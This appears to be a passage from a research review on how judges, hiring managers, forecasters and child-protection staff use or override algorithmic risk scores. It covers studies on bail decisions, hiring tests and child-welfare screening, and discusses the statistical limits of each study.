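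### Why do people rely too much or too little?

Research has found that reviewers trust scores too much in some cases and too little in others, and sometimes the same people make both errors. An organisation therefore can't correct both by telling reviewers to be more sceptical.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to stop checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes how this habit forms. In Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the advice later became wrong, the people who had learned to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is a commentary and gives no figures, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than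 for the size of the effect. Spatola adds that accepting the output can become the rational choice for employees who are short of time and have productivity targets to meet.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In the best-known study, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and a person's, which were sometimes their own. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, people chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more forgiving of human mistakes.

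Other researchers often cite Dietvorst's work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) consider this a misreading in *Algorithm appreciation*. Before they saw any errors, Dietvorst's participants had either preferred the algorithm or been indifferent. To test this initial attitude, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off) and let them revise their guesses. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. Average reliance on the advice was 0.45 when people thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The preference also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction, although academics who tried to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

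The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. With a bonus at stake, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. The preference disappeared among 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts for their jobs more often than the 301 laypeople in the comparison group. These professionals gave little weight to advice of any kind, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. Still, the results suggest that a confident professional may ignore a good score for reasons that have little to do with algorithms.

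People seem to accept an algorithm readily when they have no record of its errors and no strong opinion of their own. They also seem to stop checking it after a long run of apparently good answers. They are more likely to reject it when they have seen it make mistakes or are confident in their own judgement.

Neither trust nor distrust of a risk score is a good guide to its quality. Even a perfectly calibrated tool will regularly appear to fail, which can lead people to distrust it, while staff who never see outcomes have little reason to doubt a bad one. In bail courts, the visible failures are mostly defendants who were predicted to be safe to release. A judge could therefore come to distrust recommendations to release and still accept recommendations to detain. This is one possible explanation for the Utah judges' frequent orders for cash bail.

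### Does a score change what people weigh?

A judge deciding bail has to weigh the predicted risk against the defendant's liberty, and a government lender has to weigh the risk of default against the goal of helping poorer households. In a simulated sentencing experiment with 340 judges, seeing a risk assessment made judges more likely to send a poor defendant to prison and less likely to send a well-off one. The assessment could have done this either by changing the judges' estimates of risk or by leading them to give risk more weight.

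Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate these explanations. They recruited 2,140 laypeople, half for bail decisions and half for decisions about government home improvement loans. About a quarter estimated risks, and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Only some people in each group saw an algorithm's percentage, and nobody saw a recommendation. Green and Chen didn't ask anyone for both an estimate and a decision, because a question about risk would have made people think about risk. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the "perceived risk" behind the decisions.

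If the score changed only people's estimates, then two defendants with the same perceived risk should have had the same chance of detention whether or not the score was visible. They did not. With *r* as the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, Green and Chen's fitted model gives these log-odds of detention (the logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release):

without the score: −2.74 + 0.60*r*

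with the score: −3.88 + 0.87*r*

Seeing the score made detention less likely when the perceived risk was below about 42% and more likely when it was above that. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%.

In the loan task, people who saw the score became more cautious at almost every level of risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. The score considerably improved people's forecasts and lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed (22.1% without the score, 23.1% with it).

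Green and Chen used simulations to estimate what would have happened if the score had changed people's forecasts but not how they weighed risk in their decisions. Loan rejections would have fallen to 14.9%, compared with 23.2% in the simulation that included the change in weighing. For bail, the change in weighing lowered detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for black defendants, but widened the gap between them by 1.9 points.

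Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

The main weakness is that perceived risk was measured by averaging other people's estimates. Individual estimates probably vary more when people don't see a score, which would weaken the link between average risk and decisions. This could partly explain the steeper line in the bail task, even if nobody gave risk more weight, though Green and Chen say their data rule out the related possibility that the score only made people more confident. The extra variation cannot easily explain the loan result, where rejections rose even at low risk. But participants there may have been rejecting roughly the worst fifth of applicants whatever the percentages were, in which case a general fall in the estimates would have made little difference to their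 decisions.

Someone who looks only at the decisions could misread them. A loan officer who rejects an applicant with a low risk score appears to distrust the score, but she may have believed it completely and become more worried about default because she saw a percentage on the screen.

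## When judges and managers overrule an algorithm, are they usually right?

An override by a real judge is harder to grade than an answer in an experiment. A judge who detains a defendant against a tool's recommendation may think the defendant is riskier than the score suggests, or may want to detain more people than the tool's designers did. Once the defendant is in jail, nobody can see whether he would have turned up for trial.

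Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided these problems in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for everyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases, and release for the rest, often with regular check-ins.

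The judges generally made their decisions before the bail hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They worked from a report that listed the scores, the recommendation and all the facts the tool had used. It also included information the tool had not used, such as a detailed description of the charge, the defendant's address, and sometimes a court officer's warning that the defendant might harm somebody. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, a far smaller share than in Utah. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

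### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 miss court or are arrested again. Her misconduct rate among the people she released is 20%. Angelova and colleagues would compare this with the rate if the court had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those 80 would have missed court or been arrested again, the algorithm's misconduct rate is 15%, which is 5 percentage points lower than the judge's.

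In general, the measure is

difference = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where *M* is the misconduct rate among the people released. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky, but wants to detain more people, will release exactly the people the algorithm would release at her stricter rate. Her difference is zero, however many recommendations she overrides. It is positive if her overrides replace safer people with riskier ones, and negative if they do the opposite.

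Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, had already compared judges with an algorithm in this way. Their simulation suggested that following an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. But the judges in that study decided without an algorithm's advice, and Angelova and colleagues wanted to know whether judges who have such advice improve on it.

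### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

The 80 people with the lowest scores will usually include some whom the judge detained, and their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated these outcomes by relying on the fact that defendants were assigned to judges almost at random. The judges worked rotating shifts in a court that never closed, so for people arrested at the same time and place, the judge depended on the rota. The researchers confirmed that defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ systematically between judges, which suggests that strict and lenient judges faced equally risky people on average.

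The next step was to look only at defendants at or below a chosen cut-off on the risk score. If one judge releases all of these defendants, the defendants' misconduct rate shows how the whole group behaves when free. Because assignment was nearly random, the same rate should apply to similar defendants whom stricter judges detained.

Where no judge released everyone below the cut-off, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants below it that the judge released. They fitted a line to these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave estimated misconduct rates of 13.8% for the defendants the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers repeated this for many cut-offs and joined the results, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%. They adapted the method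 from one in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), which estimated the average risk of misconduct by race in New York City.

Extending a line beyond the data is always risky, but the extension here was short because the most lenient judges released over 95% of defendants. As a check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, then made the best and worst possible assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

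The average judge in the study decided about 610 cases and released about 510 people. Among 510 people, a misconduct rate of 16% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so many judges will look better or worse than the algorithm by chance. Angelova and colleagues corrected for this when they estimated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, but they warn that the figures for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on.

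### How much worse were the judges?

At the same release rates, misconduct among the people released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15% relative to the average misconduct rate of 15.9%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% of all judges did worse than someone who released the same number of people at random.

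In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues again report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that most made overrides no better than random. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from the working paper.

Some of these results are less certain than others. If a court released defendants by lottery, its rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested) would be 14.7%, the estimated average for all defendants. The rate among those the judges released was 15.9%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these two rates imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct if released. If so, the judges were jailing people who were much safer than those they released.

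That surprising result depends heavily on the 14.7% figure, which has a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the true figure were 16%, the detained and released defendants would have been about equally risky. The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random selection is therefore imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% estimate is more reliable, because its standard error is 6 points and several other methods gave similar results.

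The share of judges who did better might likewise be smaller than 10%, or close to zero. There is good evidence that some judges are more skilled than others, not just luckier. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose estimated misconduct rate was 1 point worse than the algorithm's in the first half was on average 0.69 points worse in the second. But a judge can be consistently better than her colleagues and still be worse than the algorithm. The tool was also only a simple points system, and when Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated model that used the same facts, the share who did worse rose to 95%.

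Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, counting missed court dates as offences. They say the city could instead release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate than it has now. But the number of offences would probably rise, because about 1,950 more people would be released each year.

### What did the better judges do differently?

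To study how judges differ, the researchers divided them into two groups. They labeled judges low-skill if the estimated probability that they did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and everyone else high-skill. A judge with an 80% chance of being worse than the algorithm therefore counts as high-skill, so the high-skill group is not the same as the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm.

At the same release rate, the high-skill judges as a group had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher. Luck probably makes the high-skill group look better than it is, because the judges were sorted and measured on the same cases.

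The high-skill judges did not override the tool significantly more or less often than the others. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor made no significant difference either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but this result only just reached significance and could easily be chance, given how many characteristics were tested.

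Both groups also weighed the tool's inputs in similar ways. They released similar shares of defendants at each level of risk, and both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole than the risk score alone would suggest.

Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated each group's decisions from the facts the tool used, to see what the judges added to these shared habits. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so they apparently knew something useful that was not among those facts. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, which means they would have made better decisions by applying their own usual rules to every case.

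The reports give some idea of what misled the low-skill judges. They were much less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts risk well. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had an aggravating factor noted by a court officer, although both facts predict misconduct. But even when the model imitating their decisions included the information in the reports, it accounted for only 1.0 of the 3.5 points by which they fell short of the algorithm. The rest came from decisions that followed no pattern the researchers could find.

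One source of such inconsistency was the occasional shocking case, in which a judge saw a defendant arrested for murder or another serious violent felony while on release from an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendants. Yet over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 for white defendants. The extra detentions fell mainly on people with low risk scores, and the misconduct rate among those released did not noticeably improve. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift.

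This supports the idea that visible failures make judges more cautious, though here the caution was brief. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

For defendants with the same risk score, the high-skill judges were also 9.9 percentage points less likely to demand money bail. They were more likely to order supervision (by 12.8 points), treatment or other conditions for drug and alcohol problems (9.3 points), and no contact with the victim (7.2 points). In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race.

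These conditions may also explain the high-skill judges' success. If supervision or drug treatment prevents misconduct, the defendants a judge releases with such conditions will have a low misconduct rate even if she predicts no better than her colleagues. Angelova and colleagues mention that the conditions could have contributed to the good results, but their method cannot separate skill at recognising risk from skill at reducing it. Both are valuable to the city, but only skill at recognising risk is a reason to trust a judge's forecasts over the tool's.

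### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Companies face a similar problem when managers can ignore a hiring test. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service work, comparable to data entry or answering calls. Applicants completed an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and could hire whomever they liked.

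The firms' main worry was staff turnover. They paid for weeks of training, but half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Introducing the test increased new workers' tenure by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

The researchers then measured how often each manager went against the test. They counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse rating and not the one with the better rating, then divided the total by the largest number possible in that group of applicants. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow leaves five greens unhired, which makes five exceptions. The largest number possible is 12, because hiring two yellows would pass over six greens for each yellow hired, so this manager's exception rate is 5/12, or 42%. Dividing by the maximum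 let the researchers compare managers who had different applicants to choose from.

The average exception rate across the 445 managers was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even when compared with managers at the same location. If managers made exceptions only when they had good private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers, not worse ones. Locations where managers made many exceptions also gained less from introducing the test.

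However, Hoffman and colleagues did not know which applicants had received job offers. If the green applicants had all turned down offers, a manager who hired a yellow one would appear to have ignored the test. They therefore repeated the analysis for groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often, and got similar results.

The researchers also compared the people managers chose with some of those they passed over. Sometimes a manager hired a lower-rated applicant first and a higher-rated applicant from the same group in a later month. Greens who had to wait stayed in the job about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and yellows who had to wait stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired before them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference small enough to be chance. Hiring reds therefore seems to have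 been the managers' worst kind of exception. The comparison covers only people who were still willing to take the job later, and they may differ from other rejected applicants. However, the researchers found no link between the delay and the quality of the worker.

The hiring study offers less direct evidence than the bail study because it compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, and doesn't calculate what would have happened if a firm had hired strictly by the test. A few exceptions by a well-informed manager could still be worthwhile. Hoffman and colleagues add that the recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. They also say that discretion may be more valuable when the work is complex.

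### When do overrides help?

The clearest evidence of useful overrides comes from demand forecasting. Many manufacturers and suppliers use software to forecast sales of each product, and planners then adjust the figures by hand. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average.

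Large adjustments to the sales forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it. Planners moved forecasts in the wrong direction more often when raising them, which suggests that they were too optimistic about sales.

A plausible explanation for the difference between large and small changes is that a planner needs a specific reason to make a large one, such as a promotion the software doesn't know about, whereas a small one may be little more than tinkering. Planners also find out how much the company sold whether or not their adjustment was right, while a judge who detains a defendant can't find out what the defendant would have done if released. The comparison with bail is only rough, because a planner can choose how much to change a forecast, but a judge has to release the defendant or not.

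Results from medicine are mixed. Abaluck and colleagues (2021), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), cited in the same paper, found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know when a guideline does not suit them. Both studies are about guidelines rather than risk scores, but overriding either means choosing a judgement about one person over a general rule.

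### Could the judges have had other aims?

An override that looks like a bad prediction may serve another aim, as the Pennsylvania sentencing data suggested. A bail judge might release a riskier defendant who has children to care for, or be stricter about violence than about missed court dates.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied forbids this. Bail judges there may consider a fact about the defendant only if it is relevant to the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. Judges might not obey the law, so the researchers also tested several other aims.

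They got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge who was lenient to certain groups might do badly overall but well within each group, so they also compared judges with the algorithm separately by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

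Low-skill judges do not seem to have been giving up accuracy for racial equality either. About a third of the judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. But the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to do better on this measure.

These checks cover most of the obvious alternative explanations, but only those that can be tested with the court's records. Judges who released parents because of their children, for example, could still look unskilled. The results do show that such judges released more people who went on to miss court or be arrested than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. Whether keeping a family together was worth the extra missed court dates and arrests is a separate question, even if judges were not legally allowed to consider it.

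Fear of blame could also influence whether judges overrule an algorithm. Albright (2025) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges were less exposed to blame when they followed a recommendation.

Hoffman and colleagues faced the same objection about hiring, since a manager might accept that a worker will leave early if that worker is faster. Six of the firms recorded output per hour for a total of 62,427 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably faster workers. The data are noisy but rule out a substantial gain in speed. They don't rule out gains in unmeasured qualities, such as reliability or kindness to customers, though these matter less in simple work that people do alone.

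Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the reply about bail does not extend to sentencing, where a judge may legitimately consider several aims at once and a risk score usually covers only some of them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2022) studied what happened when judges in Virginia began to see risk scores before sentencing people for felonies. Sentences became longer for defendants with higher scores and shorter for those with lower scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

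This was partly because judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, who are especially likely to reoffend. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame for their crimes. Judges who follow this principle will override many accurate predictions, even when they know the risk.

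## When does human review add something the algorithm lacks?

Most bail judges who overruled an algorithm made its selections worse, and managers who often overruled a hiring test hired people who left sooner. Child protection staff have a better chance of improving on a score, because they hear what a caller is alleging now, while the score mostly summarises the family's past. The best evidence for human review comes from child protection, and some of that evidence exists only because of a software fault.

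### The fault in the Allegheny tool

When Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, two models scored each child in a referral. One predicted removal from home and the other predicted another report to the hotline. Screeners saw the highest score that any child received from either model. The county later dropped the second model. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human services department, explains that this model's high scores could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect. For removal scores of 18 or more, the tool defaulted to an investigation and displayed a "mandatory" label.

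The fault had replaced some of the models' inputs with zeros. To study it, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores shown on the screen. They examined 11,802 referrals, leaving out those that the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

Screeners chose to investigate 66% of all referrals that displayed the mandatory label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and only 15% of the rest, which suggests that the screeners were right to be more concerned about the underscored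 referrals. Scores that were too high made little difference to the screeners' decisions, except in the highest band.

Staff were only about 1.5 times as likely to override a mandatory label when it was wrong as when it was correct. They overrode 43% of the labels that should not have appeared. After the tool's launch they investigated 71% of the referrals that deserved a label, at about the same rate whatever score was on the screen, so they overrode roughly 29% of the correct labels. Some of those overrides may have been justified, because a screener may have good reasons to leave a high-risk family alone, such as a recent investigation. If they were all mistakes, the overrides would have reduced errors only if more than 40% of the labels were wrong.

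It is also unclear whether staff noticed the wrong scores. They investigated referrals that deserved the label about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. They may have recognised the error, or they may have ignored the score and read the records. They can't have ignored the tool entirely, since they had investigated only 58% of such referrals before its launch.

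De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records was crucial. Screeners could still open the county's data system, where the family's history was correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was faulty, because it did not display its inputs. Staff who join later and have always worked with a score may be less practised at reading the raw records.

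Two other facts call for caution. The errors were not randomly assigned, so families with wrong scores may have differed from other families with the same displayed score. Some recalculated scores also differed from the displayed ones because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call, although the researchers expected this to matter less than the zeros.

Staff elsewhere may miss different errors from those in Allegheny, who were better at catching scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations and tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones.

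The Allegheny study is good evidence that experienced staff can limit the damage from wrong input data when they have access to the right data. It does not show that they can recognise which correctly calculated scores will prove wrong, because the researchers compared staff decisions mainly with the corrected score and not with what later happened to the children.

### Trials of staff with and without a score

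*Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. A computer assigned each household to have a score or not, and later referrals about the same children kept the original assignment.

Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and looked up each family in the tool after hearing the report. For about half of the trial, the screen showed each child's score from 1 to 20, with the highest score in the household most prominent. For the rest, it showed no scores. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Team members did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

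Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, beginning 30 days after the referral. They chose in advance six outcomes that often accompany abuse or neglect.

| Hospital visits or admissions | Average per child without a score | Change with a score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority, such as emergencies | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
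| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

The fall in injuries is about 3 admissions per 100 children. The August 2025 version of *Better Together?* reported a larger fall, of 29%. The results are encouraging but not conclusive. All six outcomes moved in the right direction, but none was significant at the usual 0.05 level on its own. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the index's components in advance but not the index itself, and a simpler count of visits gave *p* = 0.100.

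Teams with the score chose different children to investigate at each level of risk, but they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they did not investigate had less harm afterwards than those left uninvestigated by teams without the score, by 0.06 standard deviations (*p* < 0.10). Because random assignment had made the two groups equally risky beforehand, the teams with the score had apparently become better at recognising which families they could leave alone. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

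Grimon and Mills suggest that the score improved decisions, even though staff did not follow it, because it summarised a long and disorganised history and freed the team to think about what had changed. The teams' notes partly support this. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Teams may also have considered whether an investigation would help, which a prediction of removal does not show. For example, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year.

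The results on race are much weaker. Only 170 of the children were recorded as Black. Without the score, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar scores. With the score, the two rates were about the same. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The estimated fall of 13 percentage points in investigations of Black children across all levels of risk is also imprecise. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to shrink, by 50% to 80%, but these changes were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, but it came from an error in how the statistical software handled the calculation.

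In another trial, staff did respond to high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied a decision at a different stage, when supervisors in Northampton County chose which investigations needed closer attention. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors saw either the usual case records alone or the records and a score. With the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for children at lower risk. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened in decisions or outcomes.

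A drop in maltreatment reports is less direct evidence of reduced harm than a drop in hospital visits, because a child can suffer abuse that nobody reports. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no significant change in later reports even though hospital visits fell. They also warn that reports depend on who has contact with the child.

### What staff said about the scores

In the Douglas County trial, also in Colorado, the county randomly gave some teams access to a score and let researchers film the meetings. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals. Teams with access discussed the family's history and the new report and reached a view before they looked at the score. They were then supposed to take the score into account before making a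 final decision.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had intended to close a report of physical abuse because important facts were missing, but took the uncertainty seriously because of a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to pass on new concerns about sexual abuse to colleagues who were already reviewing the child's case. Across the transcripts, the score was not significantly related to the decision to investigate.

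Staff found scores in the middle of the range useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". They accepted a score without question when it matched their view, but usually looked for reasons why it was wrong when it didn't. They said it gave too much weight to old events or to a single fact such as a parent's drinking, or that it missed something they knew about the family.

Some of these objections were sound. The model did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that the accusation was against a new step-parent. A reviewer who discounts a score because of such facts is using information the model lacks. Other objections were guesses. Staff received three hours of training but little explanation of how the model worked, and some wrongly assumed that it used parents' criminal records. A reviewer who dismisses a score as high "probably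 because of the alcohol" may be rejecting a good prediction for an invented reason.

Questioning only unwelcome scores is a problem whichever kind of objection people make. If staff misjudge a family and the score is wrong in the same way, they will feel reassured, and nobody will look for the error.

The county's wider trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), also found only modest effects. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with a score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills report that the trial found slightly shorter discussions but was too small to detect effects on what happened to the children afterwards. The trial assigned scores by team and day, so a family reported twice could be in the comparison group the first time and have a score the second. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.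 Eiermann and colleagues did not examine racial disparities, so their analysis of the recordings does not show whether staff discounted scores more readily for some families than others.

### Race in Allegheny County

Allegheny offers better evidence on race, since more than half of its referrals involve a Black child. De-Arteaga and colleagues found slightly fewer investigations of Black children and slightly more of white children after the tool's launch. They found no sign that staff worsened existing disparities by following the tool's highest scores more readily for one group.

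Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used records from 2010 to 2020 and found a larger effect. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if it involved a Black child. Differences in risk explained only part of this gap, which was still 6 points among referrals with the same score. The tool narrowed the overall gap by 3.3 points and the same-score gap by 3.1.

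The racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Racial gaps can change for reasons unrelated to the tool, so the researchers also compared these referrals with serious allegations that the county had to investigate whatever the score. The result was similar.

An agency could narrow a racial gap by overlooking more Black children in danger or by investigating more white families without cause. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore looked at mistakes, using later removals of children from their homes to judge which referrals had needed an investigation. Staff missed fewer such referrals and investigated fewer unnecessary ones, for both Black and white children. This measure is imperfect because courts usually remove a child only after an investigation, so some dangerous homes may look safe in the records.

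Racial gaps narrowed mostly among high-risk referrals, where the tool made an investigation the default. Differences between individual workers also shrank. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from limiting staff discretion, and the study is better evidence for giving staff a score and a default than for letting them overrule the tool.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

All the trials described so far compare staff who have a score with staff who don't. This shows whether having a score helps staff, but not whether human review improves on the score. Testing that requires comparing staff who have a score with the score used by itself.

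Suppose 100 children come to harm when staff decide without a score and 80 do when staff have one. The score has helped. But if only 70 would have come to harm had the agency simply followed the score, the staff made the result worse by 10, whereas if 90 would have, they improved it by 10. A trial that only compares staff with and without the score can't distinguish these cases, because it measures only the fall from 100 to 80.

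None of the trials had a group in which the algorithm decided alone. In Colorado this would have been illegal, since state law requires staff to investigate some allegations even if the child's score is low. Grimon and Mills used a simulation instead:

1. They ranked the children in the group without scores by predicted risk and selected the top 30% for investigation, the same share that staff investigated.
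2. If staff had made the same decision as this rule, they used the child's real hospital record.
3. If staff had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the algorithm.
4. If staff had left alone a child whom the rule would have selected, nobody knew how much an investigation would have helped, so they tried a range of values.

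For a child in the fourth group, the estimated harm was

max(*y* − *R*, *H*)

where *y* is the harm that occurred, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation and *H* is the harm score of a child with no relevant hospital visits. Taking the larger of the two numbers prevents the estimate from falling below zero visits.

Staff with the score did better than the simulated algorithm if an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation, and about equally well if it reduced harm by more. A reduction of less than one standard deviation can still be large, since the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not was only about half a standard deviation. But the staff's advantage over the algorithm was not statistically significant, so the paper's abstract overstates the result of the simulation when it says that people and the algorithm together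 would outperform automation.

The simulation also assumes that an investigation reduces harm by the same amount for every child, except where that would make the estimated number of visits negative. But Grimon and Mills explain the trial's success partly by suggesting that staff identified the children an investigation would help most. If they are right, the simulation omits this skill and could underestimate or overestimate the algorithm's performance, depending on how much children with high scores benefit from an investigation.

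They also tested a more modest rule that would require staff to investigate the highest-scoring children. When staff could not see the score, children who scored 20 but were not investigated had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When staff could see it, these children had only 0.1 standard deviations more. The difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.070), but it suggests that staff who saw the score were already finding most of the children the rule was meant to protect.

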